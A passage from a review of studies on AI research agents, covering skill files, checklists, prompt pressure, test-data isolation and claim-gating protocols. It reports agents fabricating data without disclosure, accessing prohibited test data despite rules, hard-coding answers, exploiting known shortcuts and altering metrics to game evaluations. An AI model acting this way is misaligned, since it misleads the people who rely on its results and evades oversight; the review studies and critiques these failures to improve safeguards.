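Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order. Since Anthropic's model also rated OpenAI's agents above Anthropic's own, self-preference is unlikely to explain OpenAI's lead. The checker, which uses no AI judge, also supports that lead. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for the other agents. But the figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from only four papers, partly because many submissions had result files too large to process.

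Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, which might indicate a bias towards its own developer. With so few papers, the difference could also be due to chance. OpenAI's agents also had so few failures that a lenient judge could hardly improve their results.

The papers Claude Opus 5.5 wrote passed 90.4% of the integrity questions, but the checker certified only 14% of their numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge examined mainly headline results, since it had only two or three questions per paper about tracing numbers. They treat this explanation as a hypothesis because some uncertified numbers were traceable and others appeared in no file.

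The order of the three groups is therefore more reliable than the number of papers that passed. The sample deliberately included passing papers from each agent that had any, so the second judge's higher pass rate doesn't mean that twice as many of the 135 papers would pass. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not determine which judge was right where the two disagreed. That would require independent experts to read the code and logs behind the disputed verdicts.

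## Checklists, skill files and prompt wording

Lee and colleagues gave all their agents the same rules, but several other studies compare agents with and without written guidance, or with different wordings of a prompt. Nearly all of these studies measure whether the agent completed its task, which it can do even with a badly designed experiment.

### Seven rules for designing an experiment

AutoResearchClaw is an open-source system that turns a research idea into a finished paper. One of its skill files, aiming-lab's *experimental-design* (2026), contains seven rules:

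1. Include a classical baseline, a recent leading method and a simple but strong method.
2. Use at least three random seeds, and ideally five.
3. Report the mean and standard deviation across seeds.
4. Design ablations that remove one component at a time.
5. Change only one thing per comparison.
6. Use standard training, validation and test sets, and never test on training data.
7. Report running time and memory use alongside accuracy.

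An agent that followed these rules would avoid several common errors, such as drawing a conclusion from a single seed. The rules are better on this point than the guidelines Zhang and colleagues gave their agents, which required a fixed seed but no repeated runs. Three seeds are still few. If a method's true advantage is half the standard deviation of the difference between single runs of the two methods, comparing three runs of each identifies the better method 81% of the time, and comparing five does so 87% of the time.

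The list omits other errors, so an agent could follow every rule and still select results post hoc or overclaim. Rule 6 prohibits the crudest form of leakage, but it doesn't stop an agent from picking the best of twenty configurations by test score. No rule requires the agent to tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, justify its hyperparameters, disclose how many variants it tried, or limit its conclusions to what it tested. The skill comes with no test of whether agents that load it make fewer errors.

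Some skill files are more specific. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 163 skills for scientific work. The library's experimental-design skill explains, for example, that 100 cells from each of three mice amount to three independent observations, not 300. Kassis and colleagues maintain the library and acknowledge that they have not shown that it improves agents' scientific work.

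### How an agent finds a skill file

When a session starts, the harness scans its skill folders and gives the model only the name and a short description of each skill. The model uses these to decide whether a skill applies to its task. If it chooses one, the harness loads the full instructions, and the model opens reference documents as it needs them.

This saves a lot of space. The descriptions of all 163 skills in Kassis and colleagues' library take up about 14,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), while the complete documentation takes up almost three million. But the model has to choose a skill from very little text, because the median description is only 67 tokens long.

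Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillBuffBench* that a model can fail to recognise that a skill applies, choose a similar one instead, or not follow the one it chooses. For example, a request to find out whether a new training schedule improves accuracy need not mention experimental design, so the model might never open a skill file with that name. Similar descriptions can also make it hard to choose the right skill. In Kassis and colleagues' library, two study-design skills are among the most similarly worded pairs, and the documentation advises users to name the skills they want. Dong and colleagues plan to measure how much of a skill's benefit disappears when the agent has to find it in a library, but they have not yet published results.

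*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) provides some evidence of such a loss. In one condition, the prompt told agents to load skills that people had selected for the task. In others, agents had to decide for themselves whether to load them, or find them among irrelevant skills. Performance dropped substantially across these conditions. One model, Kimi, loaded skills in 86% of cases without being told to, but this did not improve its results.

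Developers can avoid the selection problem by putting a short checklist directly in the prompt. Fei et al. and Lee et al. both gave agents their rules this way, but the agents often broke them.

### Skills and task success

Skill files can help agents finish tasks. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks in fields including natural science, finance and software engineering. Each combination attempted every task three times without skills and three times with skills that people had selected for that task. Automated tests determined whether each attempt succeeded. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

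The average probably overstates how much skills help on an arbitrary task. While building the benchmark, Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. This is a reasonable way to make a benchmark informative, but it leaves tasks on which skills are more likely to matter. They also acknowledge that adding a skill adds text, and that they did not test irrelevant text of the same length as a control.

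In three of the combinations, the agent first wrote its own skill files and then attempted the task using only those files. Its pass rate was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never found the files it had written, and sometimes writing them took effort away from the task or the files contained mistakes stated with confidence. Asking a research agent to write its own checklist could therefore lower its performance, although this experiment cannot separate the effect of bad advice from that of the effort spent writing it.

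Shorter guidance seemed to work better. Compact skills raised the pass rate by 19.0 points and standard-length skills by 21.5, but comprehensive documentation raised it by only 0.7. The pass rate rose by 10.1 points on tasks with four or more skills, and by 18 or 19 on tasks with fewer. However, these figures appear to compare different tasks, and people may write longer documentation for harder ones.

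Agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues describe plausible causes, such as a skill that prescribed more procedure than the task needed or replaced a better approach the agent would have used by default. But the losses are weak evidence of harm. The largest was 7.4 points, or four fewer passes in 54 runs, and the standard error of such a difference can be as high as 10 points for a task that agents pass about half the time.

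*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a skill's effect depends on the agent. The study ran the same 87 tasks with three models, each in three harnesses. On 32 tasks, the same skills helped some model-harness combinations and hurt others. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, but in the trajectories agents also struggled to carry out or adapt the recommended procedures. A checklist that helps one research agent may therefore need retesting before anyone relies on it with a different model or harness.

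### A placebo for skill files

*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) included the control condition that Li and colleagues lacked. It tested four models on programming and data-processing tasks with no skills, with three skills retrieved by keyword search from a library of 216,938, and with three irrelevant skills of similar length. The models answered in one attempt and did not work as agents.

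| Model | No skills | Retrieved skills | Irrelevant skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 83% | 84% |
| GPT-5 mini | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 92% | 93% |

The retrieved skills were no better than the irrelevant ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with either than with no skill. Sha and colleagues attribute this to the extra text, since the models could already do the tasks. Another possible cause is that the search matched only the titles of skills, so many of the retrieved skills may have been irrelevant too. The experiment therefore does not rule out that a well-chosen skill would have helped.

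A second set of tasks depended on arbitrary rules that appeared only in an accompanying skill file. Every model failed every task without that file and solved between 72% and 100% of them with it. On 18 questions about details recorded in real research skills, such as the dose of a reagent, the models answered none correctly without the right skill and 61% to 78% with it. The keyword search found none of the right skills, even though they were in the library.

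A skill file is clearly useful when it contains information the model lacks, but current models already have most rules of experimental design, such as using several seeds and keeping test data separate. Fei and colleagues' agents usually left flaws in place even after identifying them. A file that repeats familiar rules might still remind an agent to apply them, but these trials give little reason to expect gains as large as those from new information. A file is more likely to help with obscure conventions, such as how a particular field corrects for multiple tests.

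These studies also measure an outcome that is a poor guide to research quality. Li and colleagues examined the skills behind the ten largest gains and found ready-made scripts, instructions for handling particular data sources, and file formats that the automated tests required. Such details help an agent pass those tests, but they would not stop it from choosing a model by its test-set score or exaggerating a result.

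### Naming errors in advance

*Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (Singh, Yadav and Blanco, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an agent makes fewer errors of a particular kind when a checklist warns it about them, although it used mathematics, logic and general-knowledge questions instead of research tasks. Singh, Yadav and Blanco ran a model on a set of questions five times and had another model sort its mistakes into categories. The second model then wrote guidance on the ten most common categories, and they added this guidance to the prompt.

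The guidance raised GPT-4.1 mini's average accuracy from 66.1% to 69.1%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 74.2% to 77.5%, on separate test questions from six benchmarks. To find which form of guidance works best, Singh and colleagues compared several versions on AIME (a mathematics competition) and FOLIO (a test of logical reasoning).

| Guidance in the prompt | AIME | FOLIO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
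| None | 52.4% | 72.5% | 62.4% |
| Descriptions of the errors, without advice | 52.5% | 78.3% | 65.4% |
| One or two sentences on each error | 52.2% | 76.6% | 64.4% |
| Detailed advice with right and wrong examples | 53.7% | 79.5% | 66.6% |

The detailed version did best, but the version that only described the errors produced about 70% of its gain, and the confidence intervals for the two overlap on both benchmarks. Almost all the improvement was in logical reasoning. The two simpler versions made practically no difference on the mathematics questions.

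This comparison may also unfairly favour the detailed version, because Singh and colleagues scored all the versions on the same questions that had supplied the errors. One worked example in the published AIME prompt includes a correct answer, 378. If that question was in the scored set, the prompt contained its answer.

Singh and colleagues also counted errors by category before and after adding the guidance, and the number fell in all but one of the most common categories. Some decline would probably have occurred anyway, because they had selected the categories with the most failures and part of any such count is bad luck. Studies of research agents still need this kind of measurement, because an overall accuracy score cannot show whether a specific warning makes a specific error rarer.

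Guidance can also draw attention away from problems it doesn't mention. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared AI reviewers with and without skill files on statistical methods. The reviewers with skill files noticed errors of inference that the ordinary reviewer missed, including a lack of benchmark comparisons. But in one case, every reviewer with skill files missed a bug in the model that the ordinary reviewer caught. A single case can't establish how often this happens, and finding errors in finished work differs from avoiding them in one's own. The case is still a reason to count errors outside the checklist as well as those on it.

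### Pressure to finish

Prompts can encourage bad research as well as discourage it. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models 33 tasks that they could not complete honestly. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a table for sensor readings with nine column headings and no data. It reported loading 2,400 rows, calculated statistics for machines that did not exist, and issued a maintenance schedule.

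Yang and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt on the three tasks with empty or inadequate data. The original version prohibited the agent from stopping, asking for clarification or reporting failure, and required it to keep using tools until the report was complete. The other version omitted these instructions. Each model attempted each task three times with each prompt.

| Outcome | With pressure to finish | Without it |
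|---|---|---|
| Completed the task with synthetic data | 36 of 63 runs | 35 of 63 runs |
| Did so without disclosing it | 13 of 63 runs | 2 of 63 runs |

Removing the pressure made agents disclose invented data much more often, but no less likely to invent it. The difference in disclosure appeared in all three rounds. The models mostly made the same decision each time, so the 63 runs are not independent and the sample is closer to 21 combinations of model and task. Yang and colleagues labelled the results themselves and did not measure how well their labels agreed.

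Yang and colleagues conclude that the models have an intrinsic bias towards completing tasks. The experiment cannot establish this, because both prompts still included a request for a substantive report. Some agents may have made up data because the task seemed to require a result. Yang and colleagues also write that every model generated synthetic data in all three tasks, which contradicts their own count of 11 or 12 such runs out of 21 in each round.

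The experiment only removed a harmful instruction. Adding a protective one, which told the agent to stop and report missing data, would test written procedure more directly. Chen and colleagues found that agents sometimes fabricated results despite an explicit instruction not to, but they did not compare the rates of fabrication with and without the instruction.

In the main part of the benchmark, where the prompt did press agents to finish, Yang and colleagues found no agent misusing test data or reporting only favourable metrics. They tested for each error in only 21 runs, too few to rule out a rate of 15%. Even so, the result suggests current models can often follow the most familiar rules without a checklist, at least in short tasks.

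### Asking for a particular conclusion

An agent's conclusion can also change when its calculations barely do. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on survey data that 73 teams of human researchers had already analysed. The hypothesis was that immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent analysed the data 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with an instruction to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

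| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to confirm | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that supported the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Average share of estimates significantly in its favour | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |

The instruction therefore reversed Claude Code's usual verdict but changed its estimates little. The agent was partly obeying the prompt, which asked for a favourable selection. A less direct prompt, which told the agent that it believed the hypothesis, changed the verdicts by no more than chance could explain.

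Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal to missing decision rules. A decision rule specifies in advance which results would count as support, such as at least four significant negative estimates out of six. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included one, compared with 8 when prompted for confirmation.

But their own figures show that omitting a decision rule cannot be the main cause. Among the runs with a rule, none of the 11 neutral ones supported the hypothesis, whereas at least 6 of the 8 confirmatory ones did. Only two of the confirmatory conclusions quoted a rule the agent had set in advance. Apparently, most of the agents that wrote a rule either did not apply it or wrote one that was easy to satisfy. Requiring agents to write a decision rule would offer little protection unless something also checked the conclusion against it.

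In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), both agents received a similar instruction to choose analyses that agreed most closely with a published paper. This lowered their accuracy on findings that could not be reproduced, to 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. A researcher could give such an instruction in good faith by describing the result that a successful reproduction should produce.

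Telling an agent to be more critical can introduce new errors. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) examined 480 statistical reports that models wrote from four kinds of data under four kinds of pressure. Factual misstatements were concentrated in two of the 16 combinations. In one, a prompt that encouraged harsh criticism led models to doubt a real effect. In the other, a prompt that sought a significant result led them to conclude too confidently that there was no effect when the sample was too small to show that. A checklist that warned only against exaggerating positive findings would miss both errors.

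### Checklists for human authors

Human researchers already complete checklists about their methods when they submit papers to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, or to the ACL conferences on language processing. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) compares both checklists with a list of 22 concerns about how researchers evaluate models. The NeurIPS checklist covers six and the ACL checklist eight, while 14 have no specific item in either. Both include an item on how authors split their data, and the ACL checklist also discourages tuning on held-out data. The comparison does not show whether authors who complete the checklists make fewer errors.

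Most of the items require disclosure, which helps a reader find a problem after the experiment is over. Ding and colleagues' proposed checklist for papers about research agents works the same way. It specifies the minimum evidence for each item, so a link to a code repository is enough only if it includes the environment, scripts and data needed to rerun the result. Such a checklist could make an agent's errors easier to detect without making them less likely.

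### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have compared research agents given a methods checklist with similar agents not given one, and counted leakage, poorly chosen hyperparameters or overclaiming in both groups. Such a trial may exist but have drawn little attention, because this literature is growing quickly. Xia and Wang compared different prompts, but they checked whether claims referred to evidence, not whether the experiments were sound.

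Kassis and colleagues outline a suitable design, in which only the skills change and the answer key comes from published scientific conventions rather than the skill's text. A third group given irrelevant text of equal length would rule out the effect of a longer prompt. Researchers would also need to record whether each agent opened the checklist, or they could mistake an unread checklist for an ineffective one.

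The tasks could contain known faults. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) planted faults in databases, such as identifiers written differently in two tables. They tested agents with no help, with descriptions of the databases, and with both descriptions and hints about the faults. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the hints. Their benchmark scores only the final answer, but a methods trial could use the same design and inspect the code to see how the agent handled each fault.

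The number of runs needed would depend on how common the error is. Fei and colleagues recorded grader-fitting or leakage in about 10% of runs. A trial would need about 430 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction to 5%, at the 5% significance level. Overclaiming occurred in 78% of their runs, and detecting a reduction to 60% would need about 100 runs in each group. Their study had 800 runs, so they could have detected a reduction that large in overclaiming by leaving the written rules out of half the prompts.

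## Rules against using test data, and keeping the data out of reach

A harness can do more about leakage than about most design errors because it can withhold the test data instead of relying on the agent not to use them. Checklists still haven't been tested in a trial, but something close to one exists for this one error.

### A warning against leakage

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks on artificial data. Each task contained a shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but fails on fresh data. In one task, the rows come in groups, like repeated measurements from one device, and each group has a random offset that the other columns cannot predict. The same groups appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can look up the offsets. Fresh data contain new groups, for which the lookup is useless.

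In half the runs, the prompt also included a rule against leakage, duplicates and overlapping groups. According to two model judges, agents exploited a shortcut in 60.2% of runs without the rule and 54.0% with it. Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Requiring agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. Six of the seven agents showed that they had noticed the shortcut in most of the runs where they exploited it, so ignorance doesn't explain these results.

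Without the rule, some of this was arguably ordinary modelling, because a user who asks only for the lowest error on a test set that shares its groups with the training data might want the agent to use the offsets. The 54% is harder to excuse because the prompt had warned against exactly these shortcuts.

A rule against one concrete act may work better. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents with internet access train small language models to do well on a benchmark. A rule prohibits training on the benchmark's test data. Prasad and colleagues ran this task with and without four of its rules against cheating. Agents cheated in none of the four runs with the rules and in four of the five without them. The runs also differed in time limit and in the size of the trained model, so the comparison is only suggestive. In *PostTrainBench*, some agents trained on test data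 despite the rule, but others took care to comply. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a filter that searched its training data for more than 70 functions from the test.

### Twenty-two violations in 75 runs

*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined a rule with a partial barrier. Five models each had 24 hours per run to improve a small language model and its harness on tasks such as repairing software. The five models could see some tasks in full, received only scores on a second group called the selection set, and had no access to the test tasks.

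The instructions prohibited agents from retrieving solutions, private tests or recorded attempts for the selection and test tasks, and from building training data around those tasks. The software-repair instructions extended this ban to material that anyone can download. The agents had internet access, but the platform blocked datasets that directly exposed the tasks.

After each run, an auditing agent examined the full record, and the researchers reviewed every violation it flagged. They confirmed violations in 22 of the 75 runs (29%) that started from the larger of two small models. In all 22, the agent accessed prohibited data, and in 6 it also trained on that data. The audit found no other kind of violation, such as a substituted model. Prohibited access also includes reading files outside the workspace and using outside resources during evaluation, so some of the 22 agents may not have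 seen test answers.

| Agent | Runs with a violation (of 15) | Average score after resetting the weights | Average score after resetting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 7.93 | 5.45 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 6 | 9.40 | 7.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 12.24 | 8.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 24.19 | 21.94 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 31.23 | 31.23 |

As in Lee and colleagues' study, compliance with the same rules varied greatly between models.

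For each run with a violation, Xiao and colleagues replaced the submitted model's weights with the original ones, kept the agent's harness, and scored the combination on the test tasks. This removes anything the small model learned from prohibited data. A search of the harnesses found no test content or code written for particular tasks, but an agent could still have built a general idea from prohibited material into its harness. The last column therefore shows scores under a stricter rule that also discards the harness. This rule lowers four of the five averages but leaves the ranking unchanged.

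Resetting the weights protects the published scores only from violations that the audit detects, and it does not prevent violations. Xiao and colleagues did not test agents without the rule or without the barrier, so the effect of each is unknown.

Blocking access can change results considerably. *Glasseek* (2026) examined agents that answer questions by searching the web, before and after their harness blocked benchmark material. One model, Agents-A1, tried to reach this material in 11.2% of its runs. Blocking lowered its accuracy in those runs from 91.6% to 46.5%, and its overall accuracy from 63.4% to 58.3%.

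### Information that nobody had prohibited

A rule covers only the sources of information its writer thought of. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a program that takes an error-prone transcript of a Quran recitation, identifies which verses were recited and divides the transcript by verse. An agent changed the program, ran a scoring script and kept the change if the score improved, repeating this for up to 30 experiments or an hour. The score is a sum of errors, so lower is better, and a program that does nothing scores 2.0.

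In the first study, the agents tuned their programs on the same 258 recordings that determined the score, and the script printed the correct verses whenever a program got them wrong. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 averaged 0.078 over three runs, and Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 0.007. But Codex's programs each contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. One Codex program mapped a particular garbled transcript directly to its verse. The instructions did not prohibit this kind of hard-coding.

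Askarbekuly and colleagues call Claude a "generalizer" because its gains came from rules that could apply to new recordings. They call Codex a "metric-maximizer" because it also made changes that only improved the score. They apply these labels to the programs in this experiment and do not claim that the models have fixed dispositions.

The second study used 151 recordings for training and 107 for testing. The correct verses were no longer printed, both agents were told about the test set, and the runs were isolated from one another. This time, Codex did not hard-code verse numbers.

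| Average error in the second study | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Training recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Test recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Test recordings, ignoring failures to reject speech that is not recitation | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Codex's poor overall test score comes from one recording. The test set had only two recordings without recitation, so when one of Codex's programs failed to reject one of them, that program's score worsened by 0.5. On the other new recordings, Codex's programs did better than Claude's. Codex had apparently developed a good general method in the first study, then added memorised answers to it.

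The same recording also accounts for most of the difference in the gap between training and test error, which Askarbekuly and colleagues calculate was 4.5 times as large for Codex as for Claude. Without the failed rejection, the gaps are about 0.064 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude.

They write in their conclusion that memorisation vanished "with one paragraph of disclosure", but the experiment does not show this because they made four changes at once, as they acknowledge earlier in the paper. Memorised training answers could no longer help on the test set, so their disappearance is weak evidence that disclosure alone would have been enough.

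The researchers isolated the runs because agents had used information that nobody had told them to avoid. A Codex run read the logs of earlier runs and another agent's unfinished solution. Claude runs twice saved notes for future runs in the agent's long-term memory. Garikaparthi and colleagues also saw an agent copy another run's data when it could not generate the data it needed.

Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the contaminated runs of the second study and repeated them. Each new run started in a fresh workspace that contained only the harness and the training data, with no test set, logs or history of other runs. Askarbekuly and colleagues also recommend checking an agent's long-term memory after every run, because it can be stored outside that workspace.

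### A separate evaluator

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, also took the final scoring away from the agent. In a pilot, they gave agents the papers, code and data of published scientific benchmarks as released, and asked them to improve the results. In 5 of 12 tasks, agents seriously gamed the evaluation by reporting results on a favourable part of the test set, using test data to choose models or settings, altering the metric, or hard-coding outputs.

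In the main study, the agent worked in a container with only training and validation data, and submitted its trained models. A second agent used a standard script to run them on the test data in another container. The two containers shared no files. A third agent audited the record and flagged none of the 80 runs (four agents on 20 benchmarks each). Auditors from three model families agreed on the 40 runs that all three checked, and each recognised all five known cases from the pilot.

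Besides adding the isolation, Zhong and colleagues repaired the data splits, clarified the metrics and chose more tasks after the pilot, and their prompt prohibited any access to test data. The drop from 5 in 12 to none in 80 is strong evidence for the combined measures, but it doesn't show how much the isolation contributed.

In at least one benchmark, on forest carbon, an agent could leak test data just by following the published procedure, because the original code selected the best version of the model by its test score. Zhong and colleagues instead set aside part of the training data for validation. The baseline's error rose from 0.571 to 0.604, partly because it had less training data.

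Keeping test data away from the agent doesn't stop the people running the study from using it to select results. Zhong and colleagues report that agents beat the published result on every benchmark, but they count the best of four agents' test scores on each one. The smallest gain, 1.1% on a protein benchmark, could be luck. The largest, 64%, is too big to be luck, and three repeat runs produced gains of 29% to 65% on the same benchmark.

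Protecting the scoring code is a separate task from hiding the test data. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested both safeguards against scripted attacks and found that each one alone stopped only attacks on what it protected, while using both stopped both kinds of attack.

### A split that existed only in the report

Hiding the test set doesn't help if the training data overlap with it. *The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an autonomous program that was building a tool to recognise songs at concerts by the band Goose. Meiklejohn had told the program to keep training and test data separate, and it reported a clean split.

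The program was learning to tell whether two recordings were performances of the same song. It had randomly divided pairs of recordings, rather than individual performances, between the training and test sets, so the same performance could appear in both sets in different pairs. Suppose each performance occurs in ten pairs and 80% of pairs go to training. If one of a performance's pairs is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other nine is in the training set is 1 − 0.2⁹, or practically 100%. Correcting the split lowered the reported scores, though the method still had some value.

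For a second attempt, Meiklejohn wrote a stricter method and reserved all 25 recordings of five songs for a final test. The program opened 22 of them while still choosing its approach. A label in a data file marked the recordings as reserved, but no software blocked access to them.

These failures need different remedies. A lock would have protected the reserved recordings, but it would not have fixed the first split, because the training pairs already contained the test performances. That problem requires a check in the code that rejects any split in which a performance appears on both sides. The overlapping groups and near-duplicates in Prasad and colleagues' tasks are the same kind of problem, because an agent can exploit them without seeing a test label.

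A test split can be too easy even when it shares no items with the other splits. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) describes automatically improved harnesses that scored nearly perfectly on one benchmark's test set, even though the researchers had withheld several task types during the search for improvements. The harnesses contained knowledge specific to that benchmark, which came from the stronger model that proposed the changes. In a separate case involving mathematical reasoning, the search, validation and test sets all contained the same artifact, so a gain on the test set did not necessarily reflect better reasoning.

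### Learning from the scores

An agent that cannot open the evaluation data can still tune to it if it receives scores. In Fei and colleagues' study, GLM-5.2 called the grader 128 times and received only scores. Such tuning can change which method appears best. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), tuning on test data instead of validation data changed the ranking of 18 of 40 models.

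Repeated scoring may do little harm when the validation set is large. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes Claude agents improving models on eight datasets while the harness withheld the validation data and returned only scores. A fresh agent with no validation data could largely reproduce the results from a 32-token summary, which suggests that the gains came from generally useful choices. In another condition, agents had the validation data and a prompt to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints in that condition, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Both the access and the prompt encouraged overfitting, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of access.

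Bertran and colleagues also tested a harness that told the agent only whether each new model beat the previous best. This worked at least as well as giving exact scores, and it limits how much the agent can learn about the validation set. If an agent tries 50 models and sets a new best seven times, counting the first model, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers. The difference between validation accuracy and true accuracy is then, with high probability, at most

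√(ln(2*N*/δ) / 2*n*)

Here *N* is the number of possible sequences, *n* is the number of validation items, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. With 5,000 items and a total risk of 5% spread over the seven improvements, the limit is 4.7 percentage points. With 51 items, the limit is about 47 points, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

In one of Xiao and colleagues' runs, GPT-6 Astra's final system solved 42 of the 51 selection tasks but only 22 of the 51 test tasks, a drop of 39 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues warn that choosing the best of many candidates inflates selection scores, but luck alone probably explains only part of this drop. If 16 candidates, the number in the longest run, all had a true success rate of 60%, each score would have a standard error of about 7 points, and choosing the best would inflate the selection score by about 12 points. Harder test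 tasks, or changes that helped only on the selection tasks, could account for the rest.

Agents may also fail to use clean data that they have. Qwen3.8-max often chose its final system based on scores from the same tasks that had supplied the training data.

### Answers the model already knows

Isolation also cannot remove test material that a model memorised during its original training. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which researchers wrote new questions to match an existing mathematics benchmark, and accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new questions. *RMA* (2026), which describes agents for research mathematics, acknowledges the same limit. Its harness blocks access to stored solutions, but the model may already have seen answers that were public before its training ended.

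Past solutions can also reach an agent through a library of advice. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) points out that such libraries often draw on the same public competitions as the test tasks. Some developers exclude the target competition by name, but this does not exclude later editions.

Invented tasks avoid the problem, as in Luo and colleagues' label-noise test. Problems published after the model's training ended also avoid it, and *RMA* used such problems for two of its test sets. Meiklejohn could test on each new Goose concert in the same way, but only once, because a concert becomes development data as soon as the program uses it to decide what to try next.

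## Protocols that block a claim until the evidence exists

Hiding the test data protects a score, but the agent can still draw a conclusion that the score does not support. A claim gate blocks that conclusion until its supporting files exist or the result passes tests that people set in advance.

### One claim through ResearchLoop

Xia and Wang keep ResearchLoop's records in a version-controlled folder, outside the agent's conversation. A claim reaches the paper in six steps:

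1. A person writes down the main research question and what would count against the expected answer. The agent may not change this file.
2. The project divides the question into smaller ones. The software rejects any task that does not belong to one of them.
3. A contract for each task lists the files the agent may use, the files it must produce and the claims it may not make.
4. The agent does the work, and the software adds the results to an evidence folder whose contents nobody may overwrite or delete.
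5. The software runs the gate for that type of claim, which checks the required files or their hashes (digital fingerprints that change if a file changes).
6. If the gate passes, a ledger marks the claim as admitted, and the paper may state it as a result. Otherwise the claim stays in the ledger as blocked or contradicted.

Xia and Wang managed their own paper this way, including the claim that ResearchLoop reduces unsupported claims. The published gate for this claim lists three files: a record of the controlled runs, a record that fixes the baselines, and the labels from an automated audit. The gate failed during the first three versions of the project, so the claim stayed out of the results. The third version included a pilot, but Xia and Wang decided that its coding exercises did not represent research and closed the pilot as a negative result. After the controlled study, the files existed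 and the ledger admitted the claim, but only for what the automated audit had measured.

All three checks in this gate test only whether a file exists, so they would pass even if the audit labels showed no improvement. The ledger has a status for contradicted claims, but a person or another check has to read the labels before anyone can assign it.

### The controlled study

In each of the 16 tasks, the agent received a folder of logs, configuration files and benchmark results and had to write a report, for instance on the cause of a slowdown. The agents analysed existing data and did not design experiments. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, attempted each task three times under each of six conditions, with a different random seed and temperature (a setting for how much its output varies) each time. A script then extracted the claims from the 287 completed reports and calculated the share that was unsupported.

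The full protocol lowered this share by 8.43 percentage points compared with an ad hoc prompt, a relative drop of 63.3%. This implies a rate of 13.3% (8.43 / 0.633) for the ad hoc prompt and 4.9% for the full protocol. Compared with a prompt that set out the work step by step but had no gates, the drop was 8.47 points, or 63.4%, which implies a rate of 13.4% (8.47 / 0.634) for that prompt. Step-by-step instructions alone therefore did no better than the ad hoc prompt.

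| Condition | Points above the full protocol | Implied unsupported-claim rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | – | 4.9% |
| Without the research-question structure | 3.39 | 8.3% |
| Without the evidence gate | 5.41 | 10.3% |
| Without the audit gate | 5.82 | 10.7% |
| Ad hoc prompt | 8.43 | 13.3% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 8.47 | 13.4% |

Xia and Wang conclude that all three components contribute. The three increases add up to 14.6 points, far more than the 8.4 points that separate the full protocol from the ad hoc prompt. Either each component depends on the others or the estimates are noisy. Noise is plausible because even the comparison with the ad hoc prompt was borderline across the 16 tasks (p = 0.08). However, that test was unpaired, and a paired test might have been more sensitive because both conditions used the same tasks.

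An earlier experiment in the same project, which Xia and Wang call properly powered, found no effect of the evidence gate in 225 runs. They later corrected the script that counted unsupported claims, because it had been including introductory sentences, especially in reports written without the gate. That correction should have made the gate look less useful, so it cannot explain why the later study found an effect.

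The definition of "supported" is a bigger problem. The script checked only whether a claim referred to the agent's files, so "Version B is faster, according to results.csv" would pass even if the file showed that version B was slower. The agent also made fewer claims under the full protocol, which may partly explain the lower rate.

The remaining 4.9% of claims had no valid reference, so the gate cannot have checked every sentence that the script counted as a claim. It would have helped to test the ad hoc prompt with one added sentence asking the model to cite the file behind each finding. If that had worked as well as the gates, the gates would have added little on this measure.

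### A test that ignores citations

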